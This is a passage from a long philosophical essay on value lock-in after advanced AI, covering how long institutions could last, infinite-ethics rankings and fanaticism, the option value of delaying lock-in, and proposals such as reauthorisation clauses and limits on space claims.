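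They consider natural disasters a smaller threat. They cite Ord's estimate that natural events have about a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation facing only natural risks would be expected to last a million years. An AI civilisation should face less natural risk than we do, partly because diseases do not infect machines. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, and the institution could use nuclear power until the dust cleared.

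The Sun will end complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, so an institution would have to spread to other star systems to last longer. Aliens might be more powerful than the institution, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite models suggesting that we will not see any for billions of years. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies would never face outside interference again, but it would eventually run out of usable resources.

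### Immortal rulers and designed successors

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes other ways values could last. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Medicine that stopped ageing could also keep the same rulers in power indefinitely.

Before they died, rulers could choose the preferences of the beings who came after them. A dictator would not need to monitor a population designed to approve of the regime. If moral progress depends on new people who see things differently, a free society might also stop that progress by mistake if it gave each new generation exactly the moral views of the last.

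People might also modify themselves. A believer could choose to become permanently certain that their religion is true. Someone else could make themselves want to obey a particular teacher and want to keep that desire.

Nobody would need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

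But a high chance of success at each step does not ensure that the government lasts. If the chance is always 90%, the government has about a 17% chance of completing the 17 steps needed to last a million years, and about a 2% chance of completing the 37 needed to last a trillion. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each step, the government has about an 81% chance of never failing. Whether it reaches lasting escape velocity therefore depends on how quickly its hazard falls.

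MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, but this is not an estimate of how long any regime will last. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It would fall by a third on average if events this century had a one-in-three chance of settling everything and otherwise settled nothing. It could also fall by a third if events were certain to settle some features of the future and leave others open. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, would then fall by only about 18%. So even if his estimate is right, most of the uncertainty may remain.

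### Reasons to expect change

Holden Karnofsky wrote a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he identifies lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove many causes of change, including death, generational turnover, natural events and rulers' limited control over their societies. He is less sure that it could remove competition, because a government with complete control at home could still face attack from outside.

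Competition might end if the first developer of advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if space settlements were easy to defend. Otherwise, the most productive and aggressive beings might take over most of the galaxy. Karnofsky treats such a takeover as an alternative to lock-in, but it counts as lock-in under the broader definition used here, because the outcome would be predictable even if no regime survived.

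History also gives reasons to doubt that a lock-in would last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. MacAskill replies that past upheaval does not show that upheaval will continue, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove each of several common causes of collapse, such as invasion, succession and rebellion. But removing one cause may prolong a regime less than we expect. They report an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

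The hazards that remain limit how long a regime can last. Suppose ten independent hazards each have a 1% chance per year of ending it. Removing nine of them raises its expected life from about 10 years to 100. For its expected life to reach a million years, the combined chance of all remaining hazards ending it must be no more than one in a million per year, including hazards nobody has thought of.

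Karnofsky also argues, as do Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, that an open society gets repeated chances to enter lock-in, so over a long enough time it probably will. This is persuasive only if leaving lock-in is much harder than entering it. Suppose an open society has a 1% chance per century of becoming locked in, and a locked-in society has a 1% chance per century of opening up. Over the long run, society is locked in half the time. If the chance of opening up is instead 0.01% per century, it is locked in about 99% of the time.

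### Whether AI is already locking in beliefs

Lock-in might also begin without anyone planning it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users and an AI adviser all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Users make their own noisy measurements. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result, which users treat as independent evidence even though it already includes what they told the AI. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become too confident and pass that confidence back to the AI.

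Suppose there are *N* − 1 users. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's belief approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the chance that anyone's belief approaches the truth is zero. New measurements arrive at a steady rate while the weight of old evidence grows exponentially, so later evidence never corrects the early errors. With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the weight of old evidence quadruples on every trip. The general theorem covers any network of trust, using the spectral radius of the matrix that records who trusts whom. The spectral radius measures whether repeated passes through the network amplify or reduce old evidence.

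To look for signs of such a loop, Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Diversity in these areas fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when an updated model replaced an older one. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, they found signs on all six measures that updates reduced diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They consider the evidence preliminary and are unsure why the drops occurred.

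This is weak evidence about lock-in over cosmic timescales. In the basic model, the false belief lasts forever because people never learn that they are counting evidence twice. Real users might learn this, and developers might change how they train their models. A fall in diversity over one year also doesn't show that any belief has become impossible to dislodge.

Much longer records have a similar weakness. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have made some of their values last for an extremely long time, since those values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. But something with a 1.2% chance of ending each year has about a 5% chance of surviving that long, and its expected life is only 83 years. No human institution has a long enough record to show that a lock-in could last millions of years, so the argument has to rest on the mechanisms that would maintain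 it.

### Turning durability into numbers

If the hazard is a constant *h*, the chances of surviving to each period add up to an expected life of 1/*h* periods.

| Hazard per year | Expected life | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 99% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 trillion years | 99.9999% |

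An institution with an expected life of a million years will probably fail before a million years have passed. To have a 99% chance of lasting that long, it needs an expected life of about 100 million years.

People who are unsure of the hazard should average the expected lifetimes under each possible hazard, not the hazards themselves. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million per year. The average hazard is about one in 2,000, which suggests a lifetime of 2,000 years. But the expected lifetime is half of 1,000 plus half of a million, or 500,500 years.

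### When an endless model is good enough

An endless model reasonably approximates a long lock-in if the better plan's total has time to overtake the worse plan's. The table shows how long civilisation must last for the total or expected total to give the same ranking as the endless model. It assumes that both futures face the same end date or hazard and that nobody lives afterwards.

| Ranking in the endless model | Periods needed if the end date is known | Expected life needed if the hazard is constant |
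|---|---|---|
| Reflect above Early | 51 | About 45 |
| Growth above Short | 100 | About 58 |
| Reflect above Short | 722 | About 697 |
| Early above Short | 834 | About 809 |

If the periods are years, a lock-in of a thousand years is long enough for all four rankings. If they are centuries, Early needs about 83,000 years to overtake Short, which is still far less than a million. The exception is Cycle and Early, because which of them ranks higher with a known end date depends on whether that date is odd or even.

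Other plans take far longer to overtake their rivals. The plan described above, with a million periods at 2 and then 6.01 for ever, needs about 401 million periods to overtake Early. If the periods are years and the institutions last only a million years, the endless model wrongly ranks that plan above Early.

Treating both plans as endless can also mislead us when one is more durable than the other. If Early has an expected life of 10,000 periods, Reflect needs an expected life of about 8,580 periods to have the same expected total. Better institutions can therefore be worth choosing even if they are somewhat less durable.

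What comes after a lock-in also matters. Suppose Early collapses after a million periods and people then have 7 for ever. Its long-run average is now 7, the same as Reflect's, so the average-reward rule ranks the two as equal. But Early has fallen short of 7 by a total of a million units, while Reflect has fallen short by only 50, so limit-discounted utilitarianism still ranks Reflect higher, by 999,950 units. Early would rank higher if it collapsed after fewer than 50 periods.

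## Choosing between gambles over permanent futures

Choosing whether to lock in institutions or wait is a choice between gambles, because people won't know how long the institutions will last or what waiting will bring. Jonsson's method for Markov decision processes ranks gambles by expected welfare in each period. This is reasonable when a model has finitely many states, but it can conflict with other principles when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes.

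### Two principles for an infinite world

Tarsney and Wilkinson set out two principles accepted in almost every attempt to extend additive, impartial and risk-neutral theories to infinite worlds. Both principles compare worlds location by location. A location can be a person or a position in space and time, but here it is a period of time.

- Sum of differences: to compare two outcomes, add up the differences between them, as in the first section. If the total is positive, or grows without limit, the first outcome is better.
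- Sum of value-probability differences: to compare two gambles, take each value that each location might have. Multiply the value by its chance under the first gamble minus its chance under the second, and add up the results. If the total is positive, or grows without limit, the first gamble is better.

Under both principles, a location that doesn't exist counts as 0, and two options are equally good if the total is zero. The total must be the same in whatever order we add the numbers. This holds for Reflect minus Early, which has only ten negative terms and infinitely many positive ones. It doesn't hold for Cycle minus Early, so the first principle doesn't rank Cycle and Early.

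The table shows one of Tarsney and Wilkinson's examples for the second principle.

| Gamble | Chance | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Every later location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ½ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | ½ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | ½ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Location 1 is certain to get a 2 under the first gamble and has a ½ chance of a 2 under the second, so it contributes 2 × (1 − ½) = 1. Location 2 also contributes 1, and location 3 contributes −1. Every later location has a ½ chance of a 1 under either gamble, so it contributes nothing. The total is 1, so the first gamble is better.

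We can therefore leave an infinite remainder out of the comparison whenever our choice doesn't change the chances there, even if it changes what happens. Suppose one act gives distant people a good life if a coin lands heads, and another does so if it lands tails. Who benefits depends on which act we choose, but everyone's chances are the same.

Tarsney and Wilkinson think many ordinary choices are like this, since physics seems to keep our influence finite. In some cosmological models, random fluctuations can keep producing minds after usable energy runs out, and our acts might change which minds appear. But we have no evidence about which act would produce which minds, so the chances of any particular minds appearing are the same for all our options. We can then add up expected value over the finite part as if nothing else existed, which avoids infinitarian paralysis.

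### When a choice affects every later period

An endless lock-in changes the chances in infinitely many periods, so we can't compare choices by looking only at a finite number of periods. Some of these choices are still easy. If an act raises the chance of Early from 50% to 51%, with extinction otherwise, it adds 0.06 in every period, and the total gain grows without limit.

Suppose an act raises the chance of a value of 7 in every period for ever from 50% to 51%, and lowers the chance of 6 in every period for ever from 50% to 49%. This is clearly an improvement, but the second principle doesn't rank it. Each period contributes a gain of 0.07 and a loss of 0.06, and with infinitely many of both, the total depends on the order in which they are added. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring values from a baseline. With a baseline of 6, each period contributes a gain of 0.01 and no loss.

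No baseline helps us compare a chance *p* of Early, with extinction otherwise, against a certain welfare of 5 per period for ever. We need a stronger principle, under which we first calculate the expected welfare of each period. This is 6*p* for the gamble and 5 for the certain future, so the gamble is better if *p* exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. Tarsney and Wilkinson find this stronger principle in proposals by Bostrom, Frank Arntzenius and Christopher Meacham. Limit-discounted utilitarianism gives the same answer when we apply it to expected welfare. At 84%, the gamble gives an expected 5.04 per period, so under these rules it is better to take a 16% risk of extinction to gain 0.04 in expected welfare per period.

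Another way to strengthen the second principle is to add up the differences within each possible outcome and then take the expectation. For this gamble, the total difference is an infinite gain with probability *p* and an infinite loss otherwise, so for any *p* between 0 and 1 the expectation is undefined and this version cannot rank the options.

Some choices about values are hard even without a risk of extinction. In one example, an act makes it slightly more likely that an infinite future population will have welfare of 2, 6, 2, 6, … instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, …. Tarsney and Wilkinson see no intuitively clear answer, because each pattern is better at infinitely many locations. If the locations are periods of time, the first pattern is better, because its long-run average is 4 and the other's is 3.5. People, unlike periods, have no natural order, and a lock-in would probably also change who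 exists. Anyone who compares futures person by person may therefore be unable to rank most plans for the far future. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that if a theory widely failed to rank options, that would be a good reason to reject it.

### When better chances in every period lead to a worse result

The two ways of strengthening the principle can also contradict each other. Wilkinson proved in earlier work that no ranking of infinite worlds can always satisfy both of these conditions:

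- If every location has a higher expected value under one gamble, that gamble is better.
- If we replace every possible outcome of a gamble with a better one, the gamble improves.

The conflict can arise even when welfare is bounded. Suppose somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of tosses picks out two consecutive blocks of periods. Welfare is 9 in the first block and 5 in the second, which is four times as long. In every other period it is 6.

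| First heads | Chance | Period 1 | Next 4 periods | Next 16 | Next 64 | Final lead over Early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | ½ | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | ¼ | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6 | −4 |
| Toss 3 | ⅛ | 6 | 6 | 9 | 5 | −16 |
| Expected welfare, counting all tosses | | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.125 | 6.0625 | |

Expected welfare is above 6 in every period, so the first condition ranks the gamble above Early. But the gamble's total ends up permanently behind Early's however the coin lands, so the second condition ranks Early higher. The gamble is infinitely better than Early if we add up the expected differences period by period, but infinitely worse if we add them up outcome by outcome.

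I would keep the second condition, because anyone who chose the gamble would certainly end up with a worse future. A defender of the first condition can reply that the gamble has the higher expected running total at every date, since some possible losses are always still to come. That is a good reason to take the gamble if the world will end at a known date, but not if every loss will eventually arrive.

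The conflict requires infinitely many possible outcomes. If there were finitely many and Early eventually took a permanent lead in each, then from some date on it would lead in all of them, so its expected running total would also be ahead. The comparison between a chance of Early and a certain 5 involves only two outcomes, so we can use expected welfare per period there without violating the second condition.

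### Why any chance of Early beats Short

One choice is between a chance *p* of Early, with extinction otherwise, and the certainty of Short. The gamble gains 6*p* in infinitely many periods, while Short provides 100 in only fifty. The sum of value-probability differences therefore grows without limit whatever the order of summation, however small *p* is. If *p* is one in a million, the gamble's expected running total overtakes Short's in period 833,333,334. The same reasoning applies if Short's total is replaced by any other finite total.

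This is a form of fanaticism, which Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines using only finite values. Fanaticism is the claim that for any finite value, however large, and any chance above zero, however small, that chance of some larger finite value is better than the certainty of the first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call nearly the same claim recklessness. Fanaticism leads to the same conclusion about infinite values, since a chance of an infinite good is at least as good as an equal chance of any finite one.

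The table shows how likely Early must be for each rule to rank the gamble above a certain Short.

| Rule | Chance of Early needed |
|---|---|
| Running totals or limit-discounted utilitarianism, using expected welfare | Any above zero |
| Long-run average of expected welfare | Any above zero |
| Discounting at 0.1% per period | Above 81% |
| Discounting at 1% per period | No chance is enough |
| Chichilnisky's criterion with δ = 0.95 and θ = 0.95 | Above 77% |
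| The example ceiling on total value | Above 50% |
| Ignoring chances below one in a million | Any above one in a million |

Discounting and Chichilnisky's criterion block fanaticism only if the same finite cap applies to welfare in every possible future. Without that cap, a tiny chance of sufficiently high welfare in the first period could outweigh any certain outcome.

Ordinary risk aversion does not block fanaticism either. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory replaces each chance with a weight, such as its square. Squaring raises the chance of Early needed to beat a certain 5 for ever from 83% to 91%. But the square of a tiny chance is still above zero, so as Beckstead and Thomas point out, a large enough prize will make up for the small weight unless utility has an upper limit.

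We can't simply ignore every outcome with a tiny chance, because if we describe outcomes in enough detail, each has a tiny chance and we would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea by ignoring only the extreme best and worst ends of a gamble's range of outcomes, except to break ties. But small differences in probability around the cut-off then matter absurdly much. For example, creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

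### What it costs to reject fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for one that has a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every trade seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them the chance that the ticket works is less than one in 10²¹.

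They prove that every theory must accept one of three unattractive claims. A reckless theory approves of the final trade. A timid theory, in some cases, refuses any increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the probability of winning it. A third kind of theory denies that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

Timidity has drawbacks even when the chances are not tiny. Suppose a raffle gives us a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could change the prize so that winning saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. The next change would raise the larger number to 100,000 and lower the smaller one to 998. Each step multiplies the likely benefit by ten and saves one fewer life in the unlikely case. After a thousand steps, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the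 original 10% chance of saving 1,000. If so, it must also imply that at least one of the steps was not an improvement.

Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism, and uses Dyson's idea of life without end as the test case. A donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one life, or to research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. He concludes that the research is better, however small the chance.

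He answers the obvious objection by arguing that our intuitions about small chances are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings weaken the intuitive case against fanaticism, but they don't show that very small chances deserve weight in proportion to their size.

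The philosopher Bradley Monton also objects that maximising expected value gives good results only over many repeated gambles, and nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble that often. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by different people, so their good and bad luck can average out. That reply is much weaker for lock-in, because a civilisation that fixes its institutions for ever makes that choice only once, and if the gamble fails, later people could lose everything they would have had.

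Wilkinson's more formal argument uses scale independence, the condition that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. Suppose no prize at some tiny chance is better than a guaranteed 6. If some prize at that chance were better than a guaranteed 1, then by scale independence a prize six times as large would be better than a guaranteed 6, which contradicts the supposition. Anyone who accepts scale independence must therefore say that no prize at that chance is better than a guaranteed good, however small. But then there must be two chances, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one.

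Total value has no natural unit, and Wilkinson thinks this makes scale independence hard to reject. People who put a ceiling on value do reject it, because they think a gain matters less when there is already a great deal of value.

His last argument concerns things we cannot affect. Suppose we prefer a safe gift to a tiny chance of a vast one, and would still prefer it whatever we learned about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. For some kinds of uncertainty about the Indus Valley, adding its unknown value to both options makes the risky option more likely to reach any given level of total value. We should then prefer the risky option, even though we know that years of archaeology would lead us back to the safe one whatever we found.

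### What it costs to accept it

Wilkinson's archaeological example uses a Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so likely that it has no expected value. People who accept fanaticism face similar reversals with gambles of this kind. Suppose Early is a version of the St Petersburg gamble, lasting 2 periods with chance ½, 4 with chance ¼, 8 with chance ⅛ and so on. Each outcome has a finite total, but the expected number of periods is infinite, like the expected ceiling on welfare in an earlier example.

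Someone who ranks gambles by expected totals will prefer this gamble to every one of its possible results. Suppose they hold one such gamble and can exchange it for another, independent one by giving up one unit of welfare. Once they learn how long their own future lasts, they will want to make the exchange, however long that is. Before they learn this, they prefer to keep their gamble, because the other has the same chances and they would lose a unit by exchanging. They would therefore give up half a unit to avoid finding out.

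Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that the problem is such preferences, not infinite utility. People with these preferences can't give the gamble any value that an outcome could have. They also violate the countable sure-thing principle. When the possibilities can be divided into an endless list of separate cases, this principle requires an option that is better in every case to be better overall. As a result, they pay to avoid information, reject expert advice and choose strategies that are worse whatever happens.

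Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem does not depend on calculating expected values. Starting from any prize, a reckless person can find a second prize so large that a ½ chance of it is better than the first for certain. They can then find a third so large that a ¼ chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers each prize with its matching chance is better than any of its own outcomes. To avoid contradiction, the reckless person must reject one of two principles:

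- A gamble that is better than every possible outcome of another gamble is better than that gamble.
- A gamble that turns out at least as well as another whatever happens is at least as good.

These arguments seem to me to greatly weaken Wilkinson's last one. Preferences that maximise the expected value of a bounded score satisfy the countable sure-thing principle, so they do not lead people to pay to avoid information. But they still make what we should do depend on facts about ancient civilisations, as the earlier section on ceilings explained, so both sides have some strange results.

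### Infinite and undefined expectations

St Petersburg gambles can arise even if welfare per period is bounded, because a future can become more valuable by lasting longer. They need not be contrived, since the earlier example with a 1/*k* chance of surviving to period *k* has the same feature. A limit on total welfare, perhaps from a fixed supply of energy, would rule them out only if we were certain of it.

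We can still compare some of these gambles. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's "Petrograd" gamble always yields one more unit of value than the St Petersburg gamble. Both have infinite expected totals, so comparing those totals gives a tie. If the extra unit comes in the first period, the sum of value-probability differences is exactly 1, and the Petrograd gamble is better.

An expectation can also be undefined. Suppose the future lasts 2, 4, 8, … periods with the same chances as before, but welfare is 6 per period if the coin first lands heads on an odd toss and −6 if it first lands heads on an even toss. The outcomes contribute 6, −6, 6, −6, … to the expected total, so the sum never settles on a value. If we add up expected welfare by period instead, the running total rises to 4, falls to 2 and keeps moving between these values over longer and longer stretches. The overtaking rule therefore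 ranks this gamble above immediate extinction, but can't rank it against a single period worth 3 followed by extinction.

### A small credence in an endless future

Few people are certain that the future will end. Suppose we think there is a 99% chance that everything ends after 20 periods and a 1% chance that it never does. Reflect finishes 30 behind Early if everything ends, but otherwise it eventually takes a lead that grows without limit. Reflect's expected running total is higher than Early's from period 3,021 onward, so every rule that compares expected running totals in the long run ranks Reflect higher. If we thought the chance of a future without end was only one in a trillion, Reflect's expected total would take about 30 trillion periods to move ahead, but the ranking would be the same.

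Unlike the distant minds that our acts affect unpredictably, the endless branch can decide the ranking here, because Early and Reflect give different chances of welfare in it. Tarsney and Wilkinson think any theory in the spirit of adding up value should give effects on such a branch absolute priority over finite effects. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If these people are fanatical, they will spend nearly all their resources looking for it instead of building a finite utopia, for as long as they have any doubt that it is impossible.

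The two aims may conflict less than this suggests. Helping civilisation to survive and flourish does much finite good, and it probably also gives later people the best chance of achieving infinite value. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that pursuing infinite value would still change our reasons. Preventing climate change would matter mainly because somebody might one day find a way to create infinite value, and the harm to later generations would be a minor consideration. The overlap helps less with lock-in, because people may agree that survival matters but disagree about whether fixed institutions make an endless future more or less likely.

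Doubt about ethics, like doubt about physics, can make preferences reckless. Suppose someone is almost sure that value has a ceiling but gives a small credence to a theory on which it doesn't. Beckstead and Thomas show that if this person ranks gambles by expected utility, as each of the theories does, and prefers any option that is better on every theory, their preferences must be reckless. Their utility must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, and a sum that includes an unbounded part is itself unbounded. One way to avoid this is to follow only the theory we find most likely. But someone who is 51% confident in one theory would then ignore another in which they have 49% confidence, even when the choice between two lock-ins matters little on the first theory and enormously on the second.

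## Whether to lock in now or wait

People who are unsure which institutions are best, or which moral theory is right, can put off the decision and try to find out. Economists have studied the value of waiting since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when to make an irreversible choice.

### What the option to wait is worth

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the basic model. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to preserve or develop a piece of land, and development is permanent. They don't know at first what either choice will bring in the second period, but they find out before that period begins. Preserving the land in the first period keeps both choices open for the second.

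The option value of waiting is the gain from choosing after learning instead of before. If the two choices turn out to be worth *A* and *B*, and E stands for the expected value, it is

E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

This value is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have left it out by replacing uncertain benefits with their averages.

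Now suppose Reflect is less certain to succeed. A rival set of institutions has a one-third chance of being worth 9 per period and a two-thirds chance of being worth only 3, and ten periods of study would show which. If people had to choose now, they would lock in Early and get 6 per period, because the rival's expected value is only 5. If they study first, they have a one-third chance of getting 9 and otherwise fall back on 6, for an average of 7. The option value of studying is therefore 1 in every later period, against a one-time loss totaling 40 over the ten hard periods.

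The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost–benefit analysis, stresses that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce our ignorance. If people were as unsure after ten periods as before, they would still lock in Early, but would have lost the 40 by waiting.

The comparison also depends on Early being permanent. If people could adopt Early's institutions provisionally, they would get 6 per period while they studied and could still switch to 9 afterwards, which is better than both Early and Reflect. Option value is therefore a reason to keep institutions reversible, and a reason to accept hard years only if no reversible institutions are available.

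Few studies have measured option value, and their results differ. The OECD reports a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing at once came to more than 75% of what they would pay on average. Neither study is much of a guide to a choice that civilisation would make only once.

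### How much danger waiting can bear

Delay can also have irreversible effects. The OECD notes that waiting to act on climate change avoids irrecoverable spending but lets warming continue. Waiting to lock in institutions poses a similar problem if civilisation might die out first.

Suppose the chance of extinction is *h* in each of the ten waiting periods and zero once people lock in. The chance of surviving the wait is (1 − *h*)¹⁰, so waiting has a long-run average of 7(1 − *h*)¹⁰. This exceeds Early's 6 only if *h* is below about 1.5%, which corresponds to a total extinction risk of about 14% over the wait. This threshold depends on how likely people are to find the better institutions.

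| Chance of finding institutions worth 9 | Long-run average if people survive | Highest acceptable hazard per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.3 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 3 | 7 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 2 | 7.5 | 2.2% |
| Certain | 9 | 4.0% |

If the study took a hundred periods instead of ten, the highest acceptable hazard for a one-third chance would fall to about 0.15%. Discounting also lowers this limit, because it makes the hard years count for more. With a discount rate of 1% per period, the hazard must be below about 0.8%. Someone who puts a ceiling on total value would accept no hazard, because Early is already certain to reach the ceiling.

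This calculation favours Early by assuming that locking in ends all danger at once. Suppose instead that the danger lasts ten periods whatever people do, perhaps because it comes from a technology that exists in both futures. Then the same chance of survival multiplies both averages, and waiting is better at any hazard short of certain extinction. Supporters of early lock-in therefore have to show that it would cut the hazard by about 1.5 percentage points per period, which is a much stronger claim than that the period is dangerous.

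Rapid technological change could make waiting riskier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that speeding up technology is like slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it, including human thought. Suppose the danger comes from new technology, while learning depends on people. If a century of technology arrives in a decade, each year of reflection brings ten times the danger. A hazard of 0.2% per period, well within the limit, becomes about 2%, which exceeds it. AI advisers might also help people learn faster, which could keep the balance roughly the same.

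### Why waiting might never end

So far the wait has had a fixed length. Suppose instead that people can choose how long to study. Each period of study is worth 2, and locking in after *n* periods gives 7 − 1/*n* in every later period. One period of study leads to 6 for ever, two lead to 6.5 and ten lead to 6.9. Studying for another period loses about 5 in that period but improves every later one. Rules based on long-run averages or running totals therefore recommend one more period, however long people have waited. But people who always follow this advice never lock in, so they get 2 in every period.

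No plan is best here, just as there was no best time to act for Hutter's undiscounted agent. *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) explains that Koopmans met the same difficulty in the theory of economic growth. If the population keeps growing and everyone counts equally, a society should save up for a splurge of consumption. The later the splurge, the more people enjoy it, so postponing it is always better. In the limit, society saves everything and nobody ever enjoys the proceeds. Shiell rules out splurges by forbidding any plan in which consumption ever falls. That rule doesn't help people choose when to lock in, because welfare rises from 2 to nearly 7 and never falls, whichever date they choose.

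Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) discuss a similar puzzle in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece is better, so she takes them all. If Eve could make the whole choice at once, she should pick some large finite number, even though no number is best. Similar advice works for lock-in because the value of waiting has an upper limit of 7. After a hundred periods of study, people would get 6.99 per period, and waiting longer could add at most 0.01.

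The puzzle is harder if Eve chooses piece by piece and can't bind herself in advance. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that perfectly rational choices may then lead to her expulsion, and blame that inability. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that we should reject this defence of standard decision theory.

Waiting another period to study is better only if somebody eventually locks in, whereas taking another piece of apple is better for Eve whatever she does later. So a generation should lock in at once if it expects its successors to wait forever, but wait if it expects one of them to lock in.

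So no fixed schedule holds if every generation reasons this way. Suppose one generation is due to lock in. If a later generation is also due to lock in, the first would rather wait. If no later generation is, the next one would have a reason to lock in, so the first can still wait. People could avoid this by setting a deadline that their successors won't reopen, but that deadline would itself be a small lock-in.

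### What gives waiting a best date

Discounting makes a best date to lock in possible. With a discount factor of δ, studying for *n* periods is as good as a constant 2 + (5 − 1/*n*)δⁿ, which eventually falls as *n* grows. A hazard of *h* per period during the wait has a similar effect on the long-run average, which becomes (7 − 1/*n*)(1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Rate per period | Best wait if this is the discount | Best wait if this is the hazard |
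|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 periods | 2 periods |
| 1% | 5 periods | 4 periods |
| 0.1% | 14 periods | 12 periods |
| One in a million | 447 periods | 378 periods |

As the discount shrinks, the best date moves later without limit, so limit-discounted utilitarianism has no best date in this example. There is also no best date if the hazard falls too quickly. After *n* periods, another period of study is worthwhile if its hazard is below 1/(7*n*² + 6*n*). A hazard that starts at 1% and halves every period is below that level from the second period onward, so a civilisation that grows safer this fast faces the paradox again.

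The example also depends on there being infinitely many possible regimes, each slightly better than the last. If no regime were worth more than 6.9, people should study for ten periods and stop. More generally, some fixed policy is always best in the fully observed, finite models that Jonsson studies. That policy need not include a deadline. In the earlier model with a 10% chance of success per period, people should deliberate until they succeed, and an open-ended search does no harm because the chance that it never ends is zero. It seems more realistic to assume finitely many regimes, since people could hardly tell institutions worth 6.9999 from those worth 7.

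### Proposals to delay or improve a lock-in

Forethought expects several choices to become permanent once AGI exists, including whether to create a world government, what legal rights digital beings have and who gets the resources of space. One way to gain time is to slow the development of AGI, for example through an international cap on the computing power that developers may use. Forethought also suggests reauthorisation clauses in major laws and treaties, which make them lapse unless governments renew them, and an explicit temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there.

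A reauthorisation clause comes closest to adopting Early provisionally, because people benefit from the institutions while they learn. But the law may give somebody enough power to guarantee its renewal. A ban on space claims preserves the chance of a fairer division and removes the incentive to grab resources first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends working out the rules for these claims early.

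Other proposals would improve a lock-in whenever it comes. Forethought wants to spread power over the institutions that govern AGI, so that no single country or company dominates, and to encourage moral reflection beforehand, perhaps with the help of AI. It also wants humble and responsible people to design whatever becomes permanent. Unlike delay, these measures are useful whether the hazard is above or below 1.5%.

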